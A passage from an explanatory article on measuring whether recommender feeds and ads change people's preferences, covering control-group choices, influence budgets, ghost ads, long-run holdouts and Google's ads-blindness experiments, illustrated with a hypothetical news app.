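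Chen and Risen then tested whether the chosen and rejected objects move apart even before the choice. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 ranks. In the second group, they moved apart by an average of 1.75 ranks, although these students didn't yet know they would have to choose. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

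In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The figures were 1.94 and 0.94 ranks, a borderline difference (*p* = 0.06). So choosing may have had some effect here, but about half of the movement would have appeared without it.

An analyst of the news app could easily make the same error. Suppose the analyst selects readers who seemed to like politics and cooking equally in January, groups them by which of the two they clicked on next, and finds that the groups' preferences differ more in June. The feed may have caused the difference, or the first click may have revealed who already preferred politics. Showing politics to a random half of these readers would have avoided the problem.

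Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical theorem is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. The error doesn't affect Chen and Risen's two experiments, which directly measured movement before the choice.

Other studies have tested whether choosing changes preferences using designs that avoid the artefact. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose blindly between holiday destinations, so that the choice couldn't reveal what they liked, and their ratings still shifted. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) meta-analysed free-choice studies without the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

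Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect of earlier choices on later ones when money was at stake. They first offered people a choice between a target lottery and an alternative that was randomly selected to be obviously better or obviously worse. Almost everyone could be expected to take the better lottery, so chance effectively determined whether a person chose or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. However, an obvious choice gives people little to feel torn about, so harder choices may have effects that this experiment couldn't detect. These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of watching the same commentator every day for six months.

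### Preferences change anyway

Whether a feed has caused a change in preferences depends on what people would have seen instead. There are many alternatives, and researchers have to pick one as the comparison.

Carroll and colleagues consider using people's initial preferences as a baseline, which would attribute any later change to the recommender. They call the idea very crude because people's preferences also change without a recommender.

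In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on how often this happens, because they needed realistic rates of change for a test of whether AI assistants can keep up with users whose preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, which produced 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks. Each time, they also named something new they planned to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

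Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events they analysed, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum movement in two to five of the six ratings | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
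| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Many of the one-point movements are presumably noise, and some larger ones may be too. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate. Including them as a comparison would help, because if ratings moved just as much when a planned trip fell through, taking the trip probably wasn't the reason they moved. The participants had also picked preferences that they thought the event might affect, so preferences in general probably change less often. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Even so, someone who compared these people only with their former selves could mistake the effects of a new job for the effects of a feed.

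### Five possible control groups

A control group accounts for life events, because they happen in both groups. It is less obvious what the control group should get instead of the adaptive feed. Suppose the news app runs five experiments at once, each with a different control group, and offers everyone the same menu in June. Readers of the adaptive feed pick political video 32% of the time. The figure for the frozen feed comes from the earlier example, and the figures for the other four control groups are also made up.

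| Control group gets | Picks political video | Apparent effect of the adaptive feed | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 26% | +6 points | What does having the app do? |
| Random videos | 30% | +2 points | What does selecting videos for people do? |
| Newest videos from followed accounts | 33% | −1 point | What does ranking add to readers' own choices of whom to follow? |
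| January's mix of topics | 28% | +4 points | What has adapting since January done? |
| A competitor's feed | 31% | +1 point | What would switching to the competitor's feed change? |

All five results can be correct. The adaptive feed makes readers more interested in politics than they would be without the app, but slightly less interested than a chronological feed would make them.

Readers without the app may watch television, talk to their neighbours or install another news app instead, so this comparison depends on what else is available. During an election campaign, the alternatives are probably full of politics too. The comparison also removes the whole app, including its notifications and comments section, so a difference of 6 points wouldn't show how much of it is due to the feed.

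A random recommender still shows people videos in the app but doesn't choose them to suit each user. Carroll and colleagues call the changes people undergo with such a recommender "natural preference shifts", and describe using it as an approximation to having no recommender. They treat these shifts as a safe reference point, so a system deserves a closer look if its users' preferences develop very differently. They acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is unlikely to be complete and that their method may penalize some harmless systems.

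But random videos come from a catalogue that somebody put together. Suppose that 36% of the catalogue is political. In the causing model from the previous section, where readers move halfway each month towards what the feed shows, a random feed takes them from 20% to 28% after one month and to nearly 36% after six. The adaptive feed takes them to 35%, so the random feed changes them slightly more, even though it uses no information about its readers.

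A chronological feed isn't a fully neutral comparison. Readers choose the accounts, but an account that posts ten times a day takes up ten times as much space as one that posts once, and political accounts probably post more before an election. Readers may also have found many of the accounts through the old feed's suggestions. Milli and colleagues add that if a ranked feed shows more emotional posts than a chronological one, its users may actually prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow, without having any way to ask for them.

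The chronological feeds in real experiments are often not purely chronological. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), platforms that keep some users on such feeds for a long time typically still filter out low-quality content and apply rules to keep the feed varied. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out. Comparing it with the chronological feed therefore mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts. If the same account uses both feeds, clicks in one may also change what the other shows.

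The result can also depend on when the experiment takes place. In simulations reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowered engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average but raised it in about a third of the months. The paper also summarizes a study in which people who switched from a chronological to a curated feed became more conservative politically, while switching the other way had no comparable effect. The feed people start with may therefore matter too, perhaps because they keep following the same accounts after they switch.

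Freezing the feed is more specific, but it can mean keeping January's mix of topics, or it can mean no longer updating the ranking software but letting it keep responding to each reader's clicks. The second version would still adapt to readers and might change them almost as much as the full system. January's mix isn't neutral either, because it reflects years of earlier adaptation, and by June it may leave out things that readers now want. A frozen feed can also hold back changes that would otherwise have happened.

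A company deciding whether to replace its feed would naturally compare it with a competitor's. That comparison reveals little about either feed's total influence. If both feeds make readers 10 points more interested in politics, an experiment comparing them will find no difference.

The frozen mix of topics is the best of the five comparisons for deciding whether the app has been following or causing the change since January, because it removes the feed's response to changing clicks and leaves the rest of the app in place. A regulator who worries about the app as a whole would learn more from the group without the app.

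### An influence budget

The choice of baseline becomes a practical matter if someone wants to limit how much a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. It compares people's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a reference policy, which is some other way of choosing what to show them. Let *D*(*t*) be the distance between the two at time *t*. The system must then meet two conditions:

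*D*(0) + *D*(1) + … + *D*(*T*) ≤ *B*

*D*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*

Here *B* is the total budget up to time *T*, and *δ* is the most the two may differ at any one time. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest that engineers could compare what people choose in a fixed context, much like the common menu for the news app's readers.

In the tracking model, the feed uses none of its budget, because readers' interest in politics grows by the same amount whatever they see. In the causing model, the amount it uses depends on the reference policy. The table shows how much political video readers want, as a percentage, and the gap in that percentage between the adaptive feed and each of two possible reference policies.

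| Months since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted with the adaptive feed | 20 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 | |
| Wanted with a feed frozen at 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Wanted with a random feed (36% political) | 20 | 28 | 32 | 34 | 35 | 35.5 | 35.75 | |
| Gap to the frozen feed | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 52.5 |
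| Gap to the random feed | 0 | 5.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 27.75 |

With a budget of 30, the adaptive feed passes when compared with the random feed but fails when compared with the frozen one. A company that could choose its own reference policy could probably find one that made its system look harmless.

Because the first condition adds up the gap at every step, a lasting shift of 2.5 points uses as much of the budget in six months as a 15-point shift that disappears after one month. The second condition limits the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran introduce it as a limit on the speed of change, so even a slow drift would eventually break it. To limit speed, they would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. If engineers average over all readers, opposite effects on different readers could cancel out.

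Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference policy open. They suggest that minimal intervention may be appropriate in some settings, while an educational system might have to be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when people's preferences are already heading somewhere harmful, as in addiction. A feed that helped a compulsive gambler lose interest in betting would use up its budget just as one that encouraged the gambling would.

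## What can ghost ads show?

Even with a sensible control group, an experiment can miss an effect because the treatment didn't reach most of the treatment group. Advertisers often have this problem. An experimenter can randomly choose who may see an ad for shoes, but those people will see it only if they go online that week and the ad platform picks it for them. Platforms usually auction each ad space, and many favour ads that the person seems likely to act on. The people who see the shoe ad are therefore probably keener on shoes than the people who don't.

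Simply comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can't isolate the ad's effect, because the two groups may already differ in how likely they are to buy. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, quote the president of comScore, a data company, who called this comparison "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement. They point out that if an ad costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale earns $30, the ad only has to persuade one viewer in 6,000 to break even. If viewers were already one percentage point more likely to buy than non-viewers, that difference would be 60 times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even. Comparing news app readers who saw a political video with readers who didn't would be the same mistake.

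### Comparing everyone

The simplest sound comparison ignores who saw the ad. Let *Y* be 1 if a person buys and 0 if they don't, and let *Z* be their group, T for treatment or C for control. Writing E for an average, the intent-to-treat estimate is:

E[*Y* | *Z* = T] − E[*Y* | *Z* = C]

Random assignment makes the groups alike, so this estimate is right on average. But it includes people the ad couldn't have reached, and their purchases vary for reasons unrelated to the ad.

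Suppose each group has a million people, and the platform would show the ad to 10% of them. Among these reachable people, the ad raises the share who buy from 1.0% to 1.2%. Everyone else buys at a rate of 1.0%.

| People compared | Number per group | Purchases, treatment | Purchases, control | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 10,200 | 10,000 | 0.02 points | 0.014 points | 1.4 |
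| Reachable people only | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.2 points | 0.047 points | 4.3 |

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce, and researchers usually want a result to be at least two standard errors from zero. The ad led to 200 extra purchases in both rows, but chance typically produces a difference of about 141 purchases between the full groups and only about 47 between the reachable people in the two groups.

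Dividing the full difference by the share of people reached gives the correct effect on reachable people, 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 points. But it also makes the standard error ten times larger, so the result is still only 1.4 standard errors from zero. An experimenter would need about nine times as many people to match the precision of the restricted comparison.

The restricted comparison helps less when an ad reaches most of the group. In the Facebook experiments that *Close Enough?* (2022) analyses, a median of 77% of the treatment group saw an ad. At that rate, restricting the comparison would turn a result of 3.0 standard errors into one of about 3.4. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) reports that on other platforms the share who see an ad can be 3% or less.

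To make the restricted comparison, experimenters have to know which people in the control group would have seen the ad.

### Public-service ads

One way to find these people is to show the control group an ad for something unrelated, such as a charity. The estimate is then:

E[*Y* | *Z* = T, saw the shoe ad] − E[*Y* | *Z* = C, saw the charity ad]

This works if the platform delivers both ads in the same way, but it fails if an optimizer, software that learns who responds to each ad, selects who sees them. Johnson and colleagues imagine an experiment that compares ads for Christian Louboutin shoes with ads for a charity that rescues sea turtles. The optimizer would soon show the shoes to people who read about fashion and the turtles to people who read about nature.

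Suppose the shoe ad has no effect, and 1.2% of fashion readers and 0.4% of nature readers buy the shoes whichever ad they see. If fashion readers make up 80% of the people who see the shoe ad but only 20% of those who see the turtle ad, then 1.04% of the first group and 0.56% of the second will buy the shoes. The shoe ad would appear to have nearly doubled the purchase rate.

The problem also arises when advertisers compare two of their own ads. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 such tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared the audiences on characteristics such as age and on 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to represent each user. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204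 tests that compared a group eligible for ads with a no-ad control group, the figure was 0.16%. Braun and Schwartz (2024) warn in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that comparing two ads this way mixes up the effect of an ad's content with the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience.

### Ghost ads and predicted ghost ads

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the platform should keep a record of the ads that people in the control group would have seen:

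1. The platform assigns people to the treatment or control group at random.
2. Whenever it has a space to fill, it works out whether the shoe ad would win the auction.
3. If the shoe ad would win, people in the treatment group see it. People in the control group see the runner-up, and the platform logs a ghost ad, which records that they would have seen the shoe ad at that moment.
4. The experimenters compare people who saw at least one shoe ad with people who have at least one ghost ad, and count only purchases after the first one.

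Let *D* be 1 if a person would see the ad when assigned to the treatment group. The estimate is:

E[*Y* | *Z* = T, *D* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = C, *D* = 1]

In the example, this is 1.2% − 1.0% = 0.2 percentage points. The optimizer no longer biases the comparison, because it chooses an audience for the same ad in both groups. The control group also sees what would appear if the company stopped advertising, which may be a competitor's ad. If the control group saw a charity ad instead, the comparison would miss the benefit of keeping competitors' ads out.

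Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites, can't log ghost ads this neatly. A website may reject an ad, for instance because the bid is below a secret minimum price, and Google can't tell whether the website would have rejected an ad that it never sent. Google therefore uses predicted ghost ads. It first runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad for people in both groups, and then a real auction that leaves the ad out for the control group. Let *P* be 1 if the shoe ad wins a simulated auction for a person at least once. The estimate is:

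(E[*Y* | *P* = 1, *Z* = T] − E[*Y* | *P* = 1, *Z* = C]) ÷ Pr(*D* = 1 | *P* = 1, *Z* = T)

The divisor is the share of predicted people in the treatment group who actually see the ad. Suppose the simulation picks 110,000 people per group, including all 100,000 reachable ones. The ad still leads to 200 extra purchases, now a difference of 0.18 points. Dividing by 100,000/110,000 gives 0.2 points again. It would be a mistake to compare the 100,000 people who saw the ad with all 110,000 predicted people in the control group, because websites may not reject ads at random.

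Johnson and colleagues tried the method on a sports retailer's campaign in 2014, with 566,377 people the simulation had picked. The ads targeted people who had recently looked at the retailer's products, many of whom might have bought something anyway. The ads raised site visits by 17% and sales by 11%. Intent-to-treat estimates, which don't use ghost ads, had about 6 to 17 times the variance of the ghost-ad estimates, so an experiment without ghost ads would have needed roughly 6 to 17 times as many people to be as precise.

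The retailer had set the optimizer to maximize purchases by people who clicked on an ad. An optimizer can do well at this by finding likely buyers, even if it persuades nobody. The experiment shows that the ads caused purchases, but it doesn't show that the optimizer chose people because the ads would change what they did.

Other platforms use similar designs. Meta runs the usual auction for people in the control group, removes the advertiser's ad just before it would appear and shows the next best one. Burtch and colleagues call this conceptually equivalent to ghost ads, although Meta still compares everyone in the two groups. The platform in *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) logs the queue of ads before dropping the ones it withholds from the control group. The log records whom the platform would have shown the ad to, but not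 who would have looked at it.

### What 432 experiments found

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, most of which used predicted ghost ads. On average, the experiments lasted 20 days and included 4 million people. The median increase was 17% for visits to the advertiser's site and 8% for conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups.

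The results varied widely. Across the middle 80% of campaigns, the change in visits ranged from -1% to more than +200%, and the change in conversions from -9% to +83%. Only 53 of the 184 experiments that tracked conversions found a statistically significant increase. The advertisers had volunteered to run experiments, and Google gave the researchers no details about these advertisers, so it is hard to say how typical they were.

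Extra visits were a poor guide to extra purchases. At the median, a 10% rise in visits came with only about a 5% rise in conversions, so people who came because of an ad were less likely to buy than people who came anyway. For the same reason, engineers who judge a feed by clicks could overestimate how much it has changed readers' interests.

Johnson and colleagues also looked at what happened after the ads stopped. They used 89 experiments with at least 28 days of post-campaign data and left out a few outliers when calculating averages. The table gives the additional effect over those 28 days as a percentage of the effect during the campaign.

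| Outcome | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | 16.4% | 2.9% |
| Number of people who visited | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the ads' effect on visits ended with the campaign. For every 1,000 extra visits the ads brought while they were running, the average campaign brought another 164 in the next four weeks, and the median campaign another 29.

In 32% of the experiments, the total number of extra visits shrank after the campaign ended. In these cases the ads had probably caused some people to visit earlier than they otherwise would have. If someone buys boots in February instead of March because of an ad, a February experiment records an extra sale, even though the person doesn't want boots any more than before.

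In another 58%, the total kept growing. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as preliminary, and the trends may be less reliable than they look. Each day's total includes all the previous days, so a few lucky days can look like a steady rise. On the other hand, Google recognized people by cookies, small files that identify a browser, and lasting effects look smaller than they are when people delete them. Advertisers may also have run new campaigns in the meantime. (Experiments on feeds can avoid this with a post-period, in which everyone gets the same treatment.)

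### How large an experiment has to be

Ghost ads remove the noise from people who would never have seen an ad, but the purchases of people who would have seen it are noisy too. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together had spent $2.8 million on the ads. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person, so with a profit margin of 50% it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a return of 25%. During a two-week campaign, people spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With *N* people per group, the expected result in standard errors is:

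√(*N*/2) × 0.35/75

This is 3.3 for a million people per group but only 1.0 for 100,000, so the smaller experiment would miss the effect about three times out of four. Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect the effect of a campaign that broke even. Only three could reliably distinguish a campaign with a 50% return from one that broke even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

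Waiting longer for an effect to build up usually makes it harder to detect. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley explain that the total effect tends to grow more slowly than the noise. Suppose the ad adds 35 cents in the first two weeks and another 5 cents in the next six. If what people buy in one fortnight is unrelated to what they buy in the next, the standard deviation of spending over eight weeks is about $150. With a million people per group, the expected result falls from 3.3 standard errors after two weeks to 1.9 after eight, even though the effect has grown to 40 cents.

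### Logging what a feed would have shown

A feed can keep the same kind of record. To test a new ranking, the news app can compute both the old and the new ranking at every visit, show the reader one of them, and log whether the two differ. The experimenters can then leave out readers for whom the rankings never differed. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) recommends a similar practice, logging only the users whom a treatment reaches, because it makes effects easier to detect.

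Computing everything twice takes a lot of computing power. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, give the example of an online shop testing new software that orders the photos on its product pages. They propose computing both orders for a random sample of visits, rather than for billions of them, and using the sample to estimate how often the two orders differ for each product. On a real experiment platform, this method reduced the standard error by 36%.

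Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, weights each outcome by how much the two systems disagree. If half of the users get each system, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the new and the old system would choose the item shown, the weight is:

(*p* − *q*) ÷ (½*p* + ½*q*)

If both systems have a 60% chance of showing a video, the weight is 0, so the viewer's response to it doesn't count. If the new system has a 60% chance of showing it and the old one 20%, the weight is 1. If only the new system could show it, the weight is 2, as in an ordinary A/B test. Jeunen proves that, with a suitable baseline, this weighting never makes the estimate noisier, and reports improvements in simulations.

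However, these methods assume that people respond only to what they are seeing now. Someone who has watched political videos all spring may click on a video that a person in the control group would ignore, even if both rankings put it at the top that day. Jeunen's weights would discard this click, though it may be evidence that the feed changed that person's preferences. Experimenters looking for changed preferences should therefore keep the data on everything people do after the rankings first differ.

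Pinterest's experiments have a related limitation. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes how, for a small share of traffic, the company randomly decides on each request whether to look for shopping content, and logs the decision. This design can show how shopping content affects a single visit, but it isn't suited to finding effects that build up over time, because the same person gets shopping content on some visits and not on others.

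Spotify withholds some recommendations at random and checks whether people play the music anyway. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* explains that the company can't just subtract one group's plays from the other's, because it counts them over different periods. It counts plays within minutes or hours of showing a recommendation, but within two days of when a withheld one would have appeared. Suppose 12% of people play an album soon after seeing a recommendation, and 15% of people without one play it within two days. Subtraction would suggest that the recommendation made people less likely to play the album, even if 20% of those who saw it played the album within two days.

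The two groups' records also come from different places. Spotify's servers log the recommendations it would have sent to the control group, while the other group's devices log the ones people actually saw, and the two counts differ by about 30%. Using server logs for both groups would help, much as predicted ghost ads do.

Spotify instead trained a model to predict both kinds of plays, and stopped recommending music that people would probably find on their own. In a test on millions of users, this cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%, with no statistically significant fall in listening to recommended content. The researchers conclude that the other 93% or so of recommendations reached people who wouldn't have discovered the content otherwise. This doesn't follow, because the size of the cut depends on the thresholds Spotify chose. Stricter thresholds might have removed more recommendations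 without reducing that listening.

The same idea could work for an AI assistant, and Jeunen mentions language models as an application. Suppose a new version of an assistant sometimes recommends a budgeting app. For each question, the company could generate a reply from both the old and the new version, show one, and log whether the new version recommended the app. It would need a specific criterion like this because two replies almost never match word for word. The experimenters could then compare users shown the old version's replies with users shown the new version's, starting from the first time the new version would have recommended the app to each user. After that, the conversations diverge, as when one user asks how to install the app and the other asks for a spreadsheet.

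### One video among hundreds

A ghost-ad experiment measures the effect of one ad, one video or one campaign, while a feed may change people through hundreds of small pushes. In the news app example, six months of the adaptive feed raised the share of readers who picked political video by 4 points. With 50,000 readers per group, this is about 14 standard errors from zero. If 400 political videos contributed equally to the change, each would account for 0.01 points. To detect an effect that small at three standard errors, the app would need nearly 400 million readers per group, counting only those it would have shown the video.

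Adding up the effects of single videos could also give the wrong total. When the app withholds one political video, its replacement may well be another political video, so the experiment could find no effect even if political videos as a whole have a large one. If the app withheld all political videos instead, almost every reader would have a ghost record within a week, and the experimenters would learn little more from those records than from the random assignment.

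### After the first difference

On platforms that adapt to individuals, Johnson and colleagues expect only the first ad and the first ghost ad to match. If someone sees the shoe ad and visits the shop, the optimizer shows them more shoe ads. In the control group, the same person wouldn't have visited the shop, so they would get fewer ghost ads. In the sports retailer's experiment, the first predicted ads were similar in both groups in price, website and expected clicks. Averaged over the whole campaign, the predicted ads differed significantly, partly because the retailer stopped showing ads to people who had bought something.

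This biases comparisons between people with the same number of ads or ghost ads, but not a comparison of everyone who has at least one. Suppose 1,000 readers in each group of the news app's experiment would be shown a certain political video. In each group, 100 are already keen on politics and would pick a political video from a common menu 80% of the time. Seeing the video makes another 100 keen, raising their rate of picking one from 20% to 50%, and has no effect on the rest. The feed then sends ten more political videos to everyone who is keen.

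The first video and everything that followed from it raised interest in politics by an average of 3 points across the 1,000 readers. In the treatment group, 200 readers get the ten extra videos, and they pick politics 65% of the time on average. In the control group, only the 100 who were keen from the start have ten more ghost records, and they pick politics 80% of the time. An analyst who compared only these readers would wrongly conclude that the videos had lowered interest by 15 points.

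By June, a ghost record shows what the feed would offer a reader who never saw the first video, and that reader's interests may be quite different from those of a similar reader who saw it. The control group's feed may also have changed if it learns from the treatment group's clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* predicts that this would shrink the measured difference.

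### Purchases are not preferences

Most of these experiments measure visits, plays or purchases. An ad can raise all of them by telling people that a shop exists or reminding them to buy something they already wanted.

Experimenters could use ghost records to choose whom to test for a change in preferences. In the shoe example, they could offer a free pair of shoes from a fixed selection to the 100,000 reachable people in each group, rather than to all two million, and see how many choose the advertised brand. They would have to select people based on the first ad or ghost ad, because the number of later ones depends on the first ad's effect.

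## What can long-run holdouts show?

Ghost ads work best for a single ad or video. To measure how a whole feed affects people over several months, a company can use a holdout, a random group of users whom it keeps off a feature or system for a long time. The 50,000 news app readers with the frozen feed are a holdout.

According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), most experiments at 13 organizations ran for two weeks or less, and companies usually extrapolate long-term effects from short tests. But at least seven platforms have run some experiments for three months or more. Facebook's test of notifications and Pinterest's test of badges each lasted over a year.

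Short tests can give badly wrong estimates of long-term effects. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment that replaced the Outlook website button on Microsoft's news homepage, msn.com, with a button for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. But the gain on the Mail button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people clicked the Mail button expecting their usual email page, then tried the neighbouring button to see what was wrong. Microsoft stopped the experiment early. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives a similar example in which a search engine's results get worse and people search more at first, but later leave.

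### Why a long A/B test isn't enough

A longer test gives people time to change, but the difference between the groups then has two parts. One is the treatment's immediate effect, which would appear even if people saw the treatment for the first time that day. The other is the change in people that has built up since the test began.

Suppose that at the end of June, political videos get 35% of clicks on the news app's adaptive feed and 24% on the frozen feed. Some of this 11-point gap exists because the adaptive feed puts political videos near the top, where anyone would click on them more. The A/B test measures only the total gap, not how much comes from the current feed and how much from a change in readers. If the adaptive feed's readers would give political videos 28% of their clicks when shown the frozen feed, then 7 points come from the current feed and 4 from the change in readers.

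Watching how the gap grows doesn't solve the problem, because the present effect can also change. In the last weeks of a campaign, better political videos may be available to put at the top, which might raise the present effect from 7 points to 9. The gap would then grow to 13 points even if readers didn't change any further.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on Google's search ads, found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment instead. The long-term effects they wanted to measure were often much smaller than the present effects, and even a small seasonal shift could hide them.

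### The post-period

They first added a post-period, in which both groups got the same treatment. Any remaining difference must then come from what the groups had seen during the experiment. They also compared the groups before the experiment, when both got the same treatment, to check that the random assignment had worked.

In July, the news app could give all 100,000 readers the frozen feed. If readers who previously had the adaptive feed then click on political videos 28% of the time and the others 24%, the 4-point difference is the lasting effect of the first six months. Giving everyone the adaptive feed instead wouldn't treat the two groups the same, because the software would already be better tuned to some readers' tastes than to others'.

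The company gets no results until the experiment is over, and the difference may fade during the post-period as people get used to the new treatment. Measuring over a long post-period can therefore underestimate the change, while a short one gives a noisier estimate.

### The cookie-cookie-day experiment

Google's other remedy measures the change while it is happening. Google recognized people by their cookies, so Hohnhold and colleagues called the design a cookie-cookie-day (CCD) experiment. It needs two groups that both get the new treatment on a given day:

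1. One group has had the new treatment every day since the start.
2. The other gets it for that day only. Each day, the experimenters draw this group at random from a big pool of users who otherwise get the old treatment.

The change in users by day *t* is then:

*L*(*t*) = average outcome on day *t* for people treated since the start − average outcome on day *t* for people treated on day *t* only

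On 30 June, for example, the news app could compare readers who have had the adaptive feed since January with readers who normally have the frozen feed but get the adaptive one that day. The campaign affects both groups, and both see whatever the adaptive feed does with the day's political videos. (On a personalized feed, the long-treated group also has software that has had longer to learn about them, which biases the comparison.)

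The pool has to be big so that each person in it rarely gets the new treatment. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used about 50 million members for each version they tested, and gave each member the new version on only 0.42% of visits, or about one in 240.

Many companies don't want to run a second experiment this large. Sadeghi and colleagues propose measuring how much the treatment group's outcome has changed since the first day and subtracting the control group's change over the same time. This method needs no extra groups, but it works only if the present effect stays constant. In the news app example, it would count the 2 points from the campaign as a change in readers and report 6 points instead of 4. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that seasonal effects big enough to matter are rare in practice. That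 may be true of buttons on a homepage, but the older design seems safer for a news feed.

### How people learn to ignore ads

Google used these methods to study ads blindness, people's growing tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, ads sightedness. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked people's willingness to click on ads after ten different changes to the number of ads and how Google ranked them. Each time, the average moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

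*L*(*t*) = *a* × (1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the eventual change and *b* is the speed of learning, which was roughly the same for all ten changes.

Suppose Google shows more ads, which immediately raises ad clicks by 6%. But people's willingness to click on each ad eventually falls by 10%, and *b* is 0.02 per day, so half of the fall happens in the first 35 days.

| Days since the change | 0 | 14 | 30 | 90 | Eventually |
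|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to click on an ad | 0% | −2.4% | −4.5% | −8.3% | −10% |
| Total ad clicks | +6% | +3.4% | +1.2% | −2.8% | −4.6% |

A two-week test would find that the extra ads are good for business. After about six weeks, they start to lose clicks.

If the curve is right, experimenters can estimate the eventual change without waiting for it, but small measurement errors can change the estimate a lot. Exact measurements of −4.5% after 30 days and −7.0% after 60 give an eventual change of about −10%. If noise changes the second figure to −7.5%, the estimate becomes −13.5%. Taking the speed of learning, *b*, from earlier experiments reduces this sensitivity. With *b* fixed at 0.02, the 60-day figure of −7.5% gives an eventual change of −10.7%.

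In Google's studies, the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on drove the change. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) lists this cut as one of two major applications of the research and reports that it was good for both users and the business.

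The researchers were often asked whether they were only measuring a peculiarity of cookies that last for months. They replied that such a peculiarity wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the results so well. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects, as you would expect if the treatment was the cause.

LinkedIn's experiment found smaller effects. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three items to nine (the usual gap was six) and gave each version to about a million members. More ads made members less willing to click on them over time, and fewer ads made them more willing, but these changes were much smaller than the immediate effects. The changes were largest among less active members, and most hadn't levelled off after three months. Members still saw the usual number of ads on LinkedIn's website, which may have weakened the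 effect.

These experiments provide good evidence that what a system shows people can change how they later respond to it. But people who stop clicking on ads may have learned that the ads are usually bad, without any change in their preferences. The news app's July comparison has the same limitation, because it measures clicks. Experimenters would still need something like the common menu from the earlier example to measure preferences.

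In 2011, Google also used the results to change its ad-ranking formula so that it accounts for the long-term effect of showing each ad. The ranking therefore favours some ads partly because of how they will affect people's later willingness to click. This would be steering if that willingness counted as a preference. Here, engineers added the long-term effect deliberately, and the change led to better ads.

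### Facebook's ad holdout
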